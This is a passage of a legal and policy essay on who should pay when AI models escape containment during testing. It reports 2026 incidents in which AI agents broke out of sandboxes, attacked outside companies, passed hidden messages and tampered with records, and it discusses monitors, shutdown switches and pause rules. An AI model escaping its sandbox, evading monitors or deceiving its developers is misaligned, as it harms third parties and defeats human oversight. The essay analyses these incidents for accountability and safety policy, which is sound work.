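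The same figures can help compare a safer test with a riskier one. Suppose the whole 1% risk of escape comes from connecting the test to the internet. Connecting it is then worthwhile only if doing so raises the chance of discovering a dangerous model by more than one percentage point, since each point prevents an expected loss of $500,000. An escape during the test harms outsiders who may never use the product, while the benefit goes partly to the developer and its customers, so the outsiders' losses should perhaps count for more than an ordinary cost.

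Researchers can sometimes avoid the dilemma by simulating everything the model interacts with. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks in which it could earn rewards by cheating. The researchers then placed it in scenarios based partly on the OpenAI and AISI incidents, where another language model made up the results of the first model's actions. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies, but no real company was at risk. However, a model may behave differently if it recognises the simulation.

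When only a riskier test will do, the arguments so far suggest that a tester can justify it if:

1. The result could change an important decision, such as whether to release the model.
2. No safer test would provide nearly as much information.
3. The tester could repair or pay for the worst harm that an escape is likely to cause.
4. The tester has checked the barriers and made sure that every task has a permitted solution.
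5. Someone who knows about earlier warnings is watching the test and can stop it at once.
6. The tester will promptly tell anyone who is harmed and bear their losses.

Anthropic now asks its outside testers to meet several conditions like the fourth and fifth. They should verify the sandbox before every evaluation and confirm that the tasks are solvable. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false. A monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds. Anthropic also wants testers to have the model itself try to escape the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access. Because this test is also dangerous, Anthropic recommends putting the sandbox inside a second one.

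OpenAI's July test probably met the first condition but failed the fourth and fifth, because many of its tasks may have been impossible and the people who let the test resume did not understand the earlier warnings. AISI's test may not have met the second, given that AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default. The third becomes harder to meet as models improve, because a more capable model can do more damage if it gets out. At some point no tester could compensate for the worst likely harm, and a test would need either physical isolation or a justification strong enough to excuse such a loss.

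### OpenAI's pauses and restart conditions

OpenAI stopped some of its most dangerous work twice in 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it paused the use of its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and it reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on the latest models it intended to release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, though smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company told reporters the changes were more than a reaction to the break-in and that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

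The riskier work could resume only if it met stricter security requirements. OpenAI wanted stronger sandboxes and enough separate barriers that one compromised program would not by itself give a model access to the internet. It also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitors found a likely breach of a critical barrier, staff had 30 minutes to show it was a false alarm, or they were expected to pause the work.

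On 20 September, an agent on a search task found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, TechSpot reported. If this alert belonged to the most urgent category, staff missed their own deadline by about two hours.

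OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It had argued that the run was safe, assuming that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model did reach the internet, and monitoring caught it, but that was of limited use without a working shutdown. The escape did much less damage than the one in July, but it showed that the August measures were insufficient, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

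OpenAI made restarting conditional on confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out more simulated attacks on its own system. It also abandoned training of the model involved and planned a new run. 日本時事新聞 reported that the pause ended on 1 October, after OpenAI had added blocks at two independent layers. The conditions were sensible, but OpenAI both set them and decided when it had met them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any developer continues a training run of this kind. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases like those used in aviation or nuclear power.

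OpenAI published its current rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. It now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection, and its strongest models continually try to break through the barriers. If a monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, it automatically stops the work and alerts the security team. According to 日本時事新聞, one reason the rules are strict is that research can involve much larger set-ups than customers use. OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 agents working together on a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow.

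According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a separate system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if that system goes down, and the system works even when researchers haven't written a stop function into their own programs. This would have helped in September, when the ordinary shutdown failed. But the 35 seconds start only when a person decides to act or an automatic rule is triggered. In late June, on-call staff advised against stopping the run, and a faster switch would not have changed their advice.

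The offline rule also ends before a model reaches the public, when staff start using it for ordinary work and it can access the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI acknowledges that this is a major change in risk, and from then on it relies more on the model's training, filters and monitoring. OpenAI cannot keep a working assistant isolated, so its duty has to change with the model's use.

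### The case against abstaining

If containment is uncertain, a developer could refuse to build the system. The usual objection is that rivals would build one anyway, open-weight models might follow within months, and the world might then face the same danger with a less careful company in the lead. OpenAI expects rivals to catch up quickly in hacking ability.

This objection is much stronger for misuse, where criminals can switch to another model, than for escape. Every company that runs dangerous tests adds its own chance of an escape. If five companies each have a 10% chance of an escape in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 41%. If one company stops testing, the chance falls to 34%. The other four might take on more work and raise their own risks, but those risks would have to rise considerably to cancel the whole benefit.

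A second objection is that better defences may benefit the public more than restraint. Defenders can use capable models to find flaws before attackers do. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that in July an American model did the damage and a Chinese one helped with the defence. If every careful developer abstained, defenders might have to depend on models from careless developers. This is a good reason to build such models and give vetted defenders early access, but it does not justify testing them behind weak barriers, which makes more work for the same defenders.

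Developers can also take measures short of abstaining completely, such as delaying a training run, disconnecting a test or discarding a model that has learned bad habits. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training after seeing signs that a model was learning to cheat, and in April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. OpenAI paused for 11 days in September. Both companies remained among the leaders, though keeping that position through a year-long pause would be much harder.

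Competition puts pressure on such decisions. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It now favours common rules, arguing that a company that holds back alone can fall behind. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal that would require developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before their models passed agreed levels of ability. OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or how a company would pass the check.

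Anthropic also wants the industry to adopt a lawful, verifiable way of slowing down together. Competitors that agree to limit their work may break competition law. Altman's support for a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development has already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit, TechSpot reported. A government could remove that obstacle by setting the limits itself. Until one does, a developer can still act without its rivals' agreement by disconnecting its own tests and stopping them when warnings appear.

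## Reasonable care: the standard in negligence law and in written rules

Negligence law requires a developer to take the care that a reasonable developer would take in the same position, not to guarantee that its model will stay contained. Eastland noted in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that American courts have said little about how much care AI companies must take. The best guides are therefore still older cases about barges, tugboats and accountants.

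### Duty, breach, causation and damage

Someone who sues over an escape must show that the developer owed them a duty of care. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), the legal scholar Bryan Choi explains that defendants seldom dispute this because courts define the duty broadly. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it owed Hugging Face no duty of care.

A developer breaches its duty of care if it takes less care than a reasonable developer would. In Choi's example, a teenager with a new licence must drive as well as everyone else on the road. Similarly, ignorance of a common technique does not excuse a developer, though it does not have to adopt research so new that few people use it.

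The claimant must also prove causation, which means showing that the harm would not have happened if the developer had been careful and that it was of a broadly foreseeable kind. A developer might concede that it ignored an alert but argue that its model would have escaped anyway. The capability gap strengthens this argument, because it is more plausible that a more capable model would have evaded the missing precaution too.

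Finally, the claimant must have suffered damage that the law recognises, usually bodily injury or damage to property. A driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone may get a fine, but nobody can sue him for negligence. This is why the software maintainer who refused code from AISI's agent had little to sue over. The same requirement would defeat many other claims over the 2026 incidents, however careless the testers were.

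### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, the employee who looked after it, had been ashore for 21 hours. An appeals court had to decide in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) whether the barge's owner shared the blame because nobody was on board. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if:

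B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so in practice the comparison is between the cost of a precaution and the expected loss it prevents.

Suppose a hacking test has a 2% chance of an escape that would cost outsiders $500 million, an expected loss of $10 million. During the test, a security alert goes off. Pausing to investigate would cost $500,000 and halve the chance of an escape. The developer could then spend $2 million on another control, which would cut the chance from 1% to 0.7%.

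| Precaution | Cost | Chance of escape afterwards | Expected loss prevented | Careless to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause after the alert | $0.5 million | 1% | $5 million | Yes |
| Further control | $2 million | 0.7% | $1.5 million | No |

A developer that pauses but leaves out the further control has taken reasonable care. A 1% chance of a $500 million loss remains, so bystanders face an expected loss of $5 million. If the model escapes, they cannot recover anything in negligence. The central question about strict liability is whether the developer should pay them anyway.

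Real cases lack such precise numbers. Nobody could have said in June whether OpenAI's tests had a 2% or a 20% chance of ending in a serious escape, and juries seldom do this arithmetic. The formula is most useful when the burden of a precaution is so small, or the possible loss so large, that any plausible estimate leads to the same conclusion.

The loss in the formula is the harm a reasonable person would have feared beforehand, which may be much larger than the harm that followed. Booth (2026) judged in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the July break-in had limited immediate consequences, but that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI therefore needed to take more care in its tests than Hugging Face's repair costs alone would suggest.

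### The T.J. Hooper

A developer may not be able to defend itself by showing that its rivals took no more care than it did. Hand rejected a similar defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank the barges. Other tugs had heard a weather forecast by radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working radio. Their owner pointed out that few tug companies supplied one. Hand still held the owner liable, because radios were cheap and effective, and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting them.

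Models from several AI companies broke into real systems during tests in 2026, and neither OpenAI nor AISI monitored its hacking test live. *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that neither could use the other's lack of live monitoring as a complete defence. OpenAI's position is arguably worse than the tug owner's in that case, because OpenAI already used suitable monitors on much of its other work.

Industry practice is more useful to the claimant. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If most developers now start checking every sandbox before a test, a developer that does not will find it hard to explain why.

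### OpenAI's decisions in June and July

A court would look closely at two of OpenAI's decisions. On 27 June, its on-call staff let a hacking test continue after a security alert, and on 7 July the company resumed testing after agents had taken over software that many research jobs shared.

The June decision is easier to defend. The alert came from a hacking test, in which some suspicious activity is normal, and the attack on Hugging Face was still two weeks away. As Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), OpenAI began its admission about the early signals with "With the benefit of hindsight". The phrase is partly a legal point, because a court has to judge the staff by what they knew or should have known at the time.

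However, the agents were also moving through OpenAI's network in ways nobody had intended, which is not normal in a test meant to be isolated. Pausing would probably have been cheap, since OpenAI described the work as "routine testing". Suppose a pause would have cost $100,000 and a serious escape could have cost outsiders $50 million. Under the Hand formula, the pause was worth making if it lowered the chance of such an escape by more than 0.2 percentage points.

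In late May, another OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. The on-call staff may not have known this, but American law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work. OpenAI therefore could not easily defend the on-call staff by pointing out that a different team had the warning.

By 7 July OpenAI had repaired the damage it knew about, deleted the messages that agents had left one another, and reported the flaw they had used (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*). The agents later got out through a separate flaw that nobody had known about. OpenAI can therefore argue that it fixed the problem it could see and that no reasonable company would have found the second flaw in time.

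This is a good defense against the charge that OpenAI failed to find the flaw, but a weaker one against the charge that it restarted the tests too soon. Staff could see that the agents were looking for ways out and had already found one, even without knowing about the second flaw. If OpenAI had kept the tests paused until it understood how the agents had been communicating, no agent in those tests could have used any flaw in the meantime.

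Causation is also easier to prove for the July restart than for the June decision not to pause the test. If staff had paused it on 27 June, they might have found nothing alarming, resumed the next day and suffered the same break-in, so a claimant would have to show that a proper investigation would have uncovered enough to change what happened. The July restart came only four days before the agents reached Hugging Face, and OpenAI already had an outage to explain. The restart therefore looks much more like negligence, though OpenAI could still argue that even a longer investigation would have missed the second flaw.

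No court has decided any of this. Sabin reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and that attorneys general in other states had asked it to preserve internal documents. Those documents could show who knew about the May warning when the company decided to restart.

### How the capability gap changes what is reasonable

A developer may be unable to foresee how a system more capable than its staff will escape. *Operational Agency* warns that a system's autonomy can hide the foreseeability and intent that the traditional rules depend on. But neither the law nor the moral argument about tracing blame to an earlier choice requires the developer to have foreseen the details. Choi explains that, in law, the general nature of the harm being foreseeable is enough.

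The capability gap makes particular escapes harder to foresee but can make escape in general easier to foresee. A developer that knows its model is better than its staff at finding flaws has reason to expect that the model will find one they missed. Before July 2026, a developer could say that this danger was mostly theoretical. Since OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, no developer testing a highly capable hacking model can plausibly say so, and neither could AISI when it began its test four days later.

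The capability gap also changes the cost-benefit calculation. In the invented example, suppose a more capable model doubles the initial chance of escape to 4%. The pause then lowers it to 2%. If the further control still removes 30% of the remaining risk, it lowers the chance to 1.4% and prevents an expected loss of $3 million. That exceeds the control's $2 million cost, so reasonable care now includes a control that the developer could reasonably leave out before. The expected loss left with bystanders still rises from $5 million to $7 million, even though the developer is doing more.

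A more capable model may also make the control less effective. If the control only cuts the chance of harm from 2% to 1.8%, it prevents an expected loss of $1 million and is no longer worth its price. A developer could reasonably leave it out, but would have to consider measures that are harder for the model to defeat, such as disconnecting the machine or postponing the test.

*Operational Agency* proposes that courts use a system's safety architecture, meaning the protections built into and around it, as evidence of how much care its developer took. This would be a practical start, because barriers and monitors leave records. Such evidence would reveal less about a failure of communication, such as the July restart.

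### The case for negligence

Many legal scholars would replace negligence with a stricter rule for AI, but Ramakrishnan thinks they underestimate negligence. His main argument is that advanced models can do so many things, in so many settings, that a rule designed for one kind of activity will miss many of the ways they cause harm. A developer can be careless when it tests a model, guards the weights, uses the model internally or gives a dangerous but properly working model to the wrong customer. The general duty to take reasonable care covers all of these, including when an unsold model escapes during a test.

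He also argues that negligence takes better account of benefits to other people. A company that tests a model's hacking skill may learn things that help thousands of organisations defend themselves, and it cannot charge all of them for the knowledge. If it had to pay for every accident while receiving only part of the benefit, it might drop some worthwhile tests. Under negligence, a court can count the value of the test when deciding what precautions were reasonable. This is a fair argument for tests that produce useful knowledge, but it would not excuse leaving a machine online by mistake, because that mistake made Anthropic's tests no more informative.

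Choi defends negligence for a different reason. He thinks much AI policy focuses too much on the technology and too little on the people who design, test and maintain it, which lets engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause. A negligence case would focus on their decisions. For OpenAI, the important evidence would then be how people responded to the May and June warnings. The agents' ingenuity would matter mainly as something those people should have expected.

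Choi is less sure what standard to hold AI developers to. Engineers have argued for decades about what counts as reasonable software development without settling it. He therefore suggests that AI developers might be better judged like doctors, by whether they followed an established practice in their field. A doctor who follows a respected minority school of medicine is not negligent just because most doctors disagree. Under this standard, experts would have to testify about the industry's practice, and courts could still condemn practices that are obviously unacceptable.

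This would give up much of the protection that *The T.J. Hooper* offers victims. If most developers had been running hacking tests without live monitoring, a developer could have defended itself by showing that the practice was common. The medical comparison also only works for a profession with settled customs and long experience of what goes wrong. AI developers had little experience of escapes before 2026, and at least two organisations have since abandoned practices they had considered acceptable. Ordinary reasonable care seems the better standard until there are customs worth deferring to.

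Focusing on individual builders can also miss a failure of the organisation. OpenAI could have been careless as a company in not passing the earlier warnings to the leaders who restarted the tests, even if each person acted sensibly on the information they had.

### The malfunction doctrine

A victim may know that a model attacked it but not know what happened inside the developer. Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" for such cases. A claimant who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned would have enough evidence of carelessness to get the case to a jury, which could find against the developer without further proof. In a more aggressive version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

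The idea resembles the old rule of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that someone inside was careless, because barrels do not usually fall from windows when people take care. A court applying the traditional rule to AI would have to ask whether escapes usually happen because of negligence, and it has few past escapes to go on. Under Ramakrishnan's doctrine, the court would instead ask a more specific question about the model's behaviour.

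He offers several definitions of a malfunction. It could be behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort, such as fraud, if a person did it, behaviour that violates clear expectations of safety, or behaviour the developer specifically did not want.

The choice of definition matters for the 2026 incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably meet any of these definitions, particularly the agents that recognised the attack was outside their task. Anthropic's models are harder to classify under the first definition. A human security tester who had been told the target was fictional might lack the intent that a hacking charge requires, so a court might not call the same behaviour criminal. The models' break-in would more clearly be a malfunction under the second definition, because companies reasonably expect that other people's tests will not attack them.

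Ramakrishnan points out that victims may struggle to find expert witnesses even when they have the documents. Many people who understand these systems work or have worked for the leading developers, and may still own shares in them. Independent evaluators depend on developers for access to models. His doctrine would let a victim reach a jury without such a witness.

A careful developer might object that this amounts to strict liability, since juries may find it hard to believe that a company was careful when its model has broken into a bank. The objection has some force against the version that reverses the burden of proof. Under the milder version, a jury may infer carelessness but does not have to, and the developer can present any records of its checks, alerts and pauses. The doctrine also reduces one advantage of secrecy, because a company could no longer defeat a claim just by revealing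 too little for the victim to prove a breach. It does not help victims who never learn whose model attacked them.

### When the victim has only lost money

Suppose an escaped model gets into a company's database, damages nothing and leaves. The company then spends $2 million on investigators and new security. Under traditional negligence law, the company might recover nothing from whoever carelessly let the model out, although most people would expect that party to pay.

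The obstacle is the rule limiting liability for purely economic loss, which is financial loss not caused by injury to the claimant or damage to their property. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money by relying on an inaccurate audit that accountants had carelessly prepared. New York's highest court refused to hold the accountants liable for negligence because they had no special relationship with the lender. Courts fear that without this limit, a single careless act could create liability to an unlimited number of people.

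Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with a stock trader who also trains parrots. A parrot escapes and says things about share prices that sound intelligent, and someone who follows its advice loses money. The trader owes that person nothing. Existing law does not clearly distinguish the parrot from an AI agent that escapes and defrauds someone, although the two cases seem very different.

He also discusses a case much like a break-in, in which a model repeatedly enters a database without causing tangible harm, but the owner has to spend heavily on protection. He concludes that tort law currently offers the owner no remedy. Hugging Face could argue that its servers were damaged because it had to rebuild them, but a court would have to decide whether a server that still works counts as damaged once an intruder has controlled it. The company whose records Claude Opus 4.7 deleted can more easily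 argue that it lost property, if a court accepts that data is property.

Choi notes that a minority of courts allow recovery for purely economic loss when they can limit it to an identifiable group, and that courts have also made exceptions to the rule for professional malpractice and some data breaches. Fear of unlimited liability is a weak reason to deny recovery when a model breaks into one named company, but a stronger one when it puts malicious software in a public repository from which thousands of strangers might download it.

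Ramakrishnan would add a duty for developers to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. He finds some support in a 2023 decision of New York's highest court, *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*. An investment bank's employee had defrauded an outsider, and the court allowed a claim that the bank had negligently supervised him, even though the loss was purely economic. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud.

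That reasoning fits OpenAI's position in July fairly well. The company had both trained and supervised its agents, and it had already seen them break rules. The analogy would be weaker for a developer whose model had shown no earlier sign of trouble.

Developers can also be sued on grounds other than negligence. On 29 September, the public interest group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in California under the state's laws on unfair competition and computer access (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST wants an injunction, a court order that would stop OpenAI from knowingly causing such access again. OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

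LASST faces a different difficulty, which is showing knowledge. It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", meaning that they deliberately avoided finding out. It points to the company's decisions to switch off safeguards and to give agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. OpenAI maintains that its models' actions were unintended. Negligence law often does not cover purely economic loss, and computer-access laws, which can cover an intrusion that damages nothing, generally require more than carelessness. A developer that carelessly lets a model break into a company without damaging anything may therefore be liable under neither.

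### What lawsuits cannot do

Negligence law can discourage a company from studying its model's risks, as a commenter on the no-fault proposal objected. Ramakrishnan thinks it can also discourage companies from disclosing harm they have already caused. He finds this especially worrying for AI, because society depends on a few developers to discover how dangerous their systems are.

The threat of paying damages also does not work well for harm that would bankrupt the developer. A company worth $10 billion has no more to lose from causing a $100 billion disaster than from a $10 billion one. Ramakrishnan adds that a company already facing a ruinous claim might take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

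Legislatures could reduce these problems. He suggests that a developer that harms someone should pay extra damages if it failed to look for the harm, failed to disclose it, or hired no competent independent investigators. After certain catastrophes, a developer's directors might have to pay personally if the company had left out a safety measure that a comparable company used. But he doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and wants independent bodies to check developers' precautions before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he thought detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now writes that they are emerging.

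### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most direct American rule on containment. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The plan must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

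The law therefore covers models that are still inside the company, but only for catastrophic risks, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers also write their own plans, so a company with a vague plan has less to comply with than one that makes precise promises.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would not count as a loss of control. One other category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it.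 OpenAI's agents did try to tamper with records, but lawyers could dispute whether that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties and a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but it takes effect too late to apply to any of the 2026 tests.

These laws may matter most through negligence cases. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that when a company breaks a law meant to prevent the kind of harm it caused, courts often treat the violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care, so a company that obeys the law can still be found negligent. If a developer published a plan to stop suspicious tests and then let one run, a plaintiff could cite the plan against it.

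### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Under the Act, the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them with fines on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the agents attacked Hugging Face.

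The Act is weaker on internal tests because it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when it took part in the break-in, but the research model was not, so the Act may not cover the more dangerous of the two.

A voluntary code of practice fills in some of the detail. Every signatory agrees to assess the risks of loss of control and cyberattacks, starting during development, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning about it. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act, but can show that it does in another way.

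### Bills, promises and demands in Washington

Congress has not agreed on a federal framework for AI, which leaves developers subject to state laws and general statutes, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow, restrict or shut down a model in an emergency, including a loss of control.

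The bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A company that could not shut down its model would face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order would face up to $20 million a day. Covered companies would also have to report certain incidents and keep forensic records, including the model's weights.

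The duty to keep records might be as useful as the switch. OpenAI could have stopped its June test at any time but chose not to, and the government could not have ordered a stop to a test it didn't know about. Good records would help investigators and victims find out why nobody acted. For example, when OpenAI deleted the agents' messages in July, it would have had to keep copies of any that the rules covered.

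The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which models and incidents the bill covers, which would partly determine how much of internal testing it applies to. The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

The government can already restrict a model, though less precisely. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it suspended access for everyone, as Roll Call reported. The suspension stopped customers from misusing the models, but restricting who may use a model does little to contain it during a test.

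Leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September that sets out "layers of controls and audits" they should adopt. The accord is voluntary but could still have legal effects. Roll Call reported that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told senators that the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could help hold AI companies accountable in civil court. A company that publicly promised audits but never carried them out might face a deception claim.

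Ramakrishnan also argues that developers who promised governments they would guard against dangerous behaviour should not be able to deny in court that they had a duty to do so. Victims usually cannot show that they relied on such a promise, but their governments may have held back from regulating because of it. Courts would have to extend existing law to accept this argument, and a company could answer that it signed only because the promise was not legally binding.

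On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed its false police tip, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. Eastland reported that the consequences for failing to comply were unspecified. The demand sets no minimum level of harm, so unlike SB 53, it would clearly cover a break-in that injured nobody. But a task force's statement does not create a legal duty by itself, and a company could reasonably ask what counts as an incident and whom it has to tell.

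When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, ordinary negligence law and SB 53 applied most clearly to the company's internal testing. Neither set a fixed deadline for telling Hugging Face, since reports under SB 53 go to the state.

| Rule | Legal force | Does it cover internal tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence law | Binding | Yes, if a test causes the right kind of damage |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Yes, for catastrophic risks from internal use |
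| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Generally not before a model goes on the market |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Partly, as risk assessment begins during development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Depends partly on rules an agency would write |
| White House accord | Voluntary | It covers safe development in general terms |
| October disclosure demand | No stated penalty | Yes, on its wording |

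## Strict liability: paying for an escape without fault

Under negligence law, a careful developer whose model escapes through a flaw that nobody could have found owes the victim nothing. Strict liability would make that developer pay anyway. Long before computers existed, courts applied strict liability to dangerous things that escaped, and the leading case concerns water that escaped from a reservoir.

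### A reservoir and an elephant

In 1860 John Rylands, a mill owner in Lancashire, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site but did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not known about the shafts, but in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) Britain's highest court made him pay. Under this rule, anyone who keeps a thing "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must "keep it in at his peril", as quoted in The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026).

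The article, by the law professor Deven Desai, suggests that a lawyer could use this kind of liability against a company that loses control of software meant to stay in a sandbox. The original rule fits such a case well, and would also stop a developer from blaming an outside tester, since Rylands had to pay for his contractors' mistake. Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular would then matter only to those two companies, not to the organisations their tests reached.

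The 1868 judgment confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, and English courts have narrowed it a great deal since. In *Read v Lyons* (1947), an inspector injured by a shell explosion inside a munitions factory could not rely on the rule because nothing had escaped from the factory. *Cambridge Water* (1994) added that the kind of damage must be foreseeable. *Transco v Stockport* (2003) limited the rule to exceptional dangers from extraordinary uses of land, and treated it as protecting land rather than people's bodies. Australia's highest court went further in 1994 and absorbed the rule into negligence.

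In this modern form, the rule would probably not help Hugging Face. A court would have to treat the commands OpenAI's agents sent over the internet as an escape from land, like the water that flooded Fletcher's mine. It would also have to treat damage to servers and data as damage to land, which is harder to accept.

Strict liability for wild animals does not depend on land. Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares advanced AI to a neighbour's pet tiger, whose owner must pay if it bites someone, however good the cage was. Courts consider the species, not the individual animal. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which knocked over a booth and injured a woman inside. The elephant was tame and well trained, but the circus still had to pay because the law classes elephants as dangerous. A dog's owner is traditionally strictly liable only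 after having reason to know that the particular dog is dangerous, although many American states now have stricter laws on dog bites.

If courts treated highly capable hacking models like elephants, a developer could not defend itself by pointing to a model's good behaviour in earlier tests. That seems right, because the Anthropic research model that stopped its attack in the original run usually carried on when researchers restarted it. Under the rule for dogs, a developer would be strictly liable only after a warning, and OpenAI had several warnings before July. But that rule, like negligence law, gives a developer a reason not to find out how its model behaves.

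The rule for elephants has a different difficulty. It classifies animals as dangerous by species, but a model's danger also depends on how it is set up. OpenAI found that instructions and surrounding software could greatly change how often its models attacked systems outside their task. A rule for AI would therefore have to depend partly on what the developer is doing with the model, as an existing rule in American law already does for other activities.

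### Abnormally dangerous activities

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow but do not have to. Under its Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if:

1. It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
2. It is not in common usage.

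Blasting with dynamite is the standard example of an activity that carries strict liability. The older Second Restatement, which many states still use, lists six factors for courts to weigh. One is how common the activity is, so common use counts against strict liability but doesn't rule it out.

The capability gap is the main reason to think that testing an advanced model meets the first condition. If a model can find openings that the people containing it cannot, it may escape even when they are careful. Renee Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) argues for strict liability partly on the ground that AI's creators admit they do not know what it can do. Developers still make such admissions. The Conversation notes that Anthropic's October filing for its stock-market listing described extraordinary risks from its models over many pages, which a claimant could quote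 in court.

A developer's best answer to a negligence claim may be that no amount of care would have contained the model, but a court that accepts this argument is much closer to finding the activity abnormally dangerous.

Some escapes would fail the first condition, however. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a railway tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago, and the railway wanted the chemical's shipper held strictly liable for the cleanup. Judge Richard Posner refused because the leak seemed to result from carelessness, and he saw no reason to think that ordinary care could not prevent such leaks. The open connection in Irregular's tests resembles that leak.

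The same reasoning would exclude a test on a machine with no connection to any other, because that precaution leaves little risk of a break-in. A hacking test is a much better candidate for strict liability if it needs some route to the outside, as OpenAI's did, or if it is run by thousands of agents that can learn from one another.

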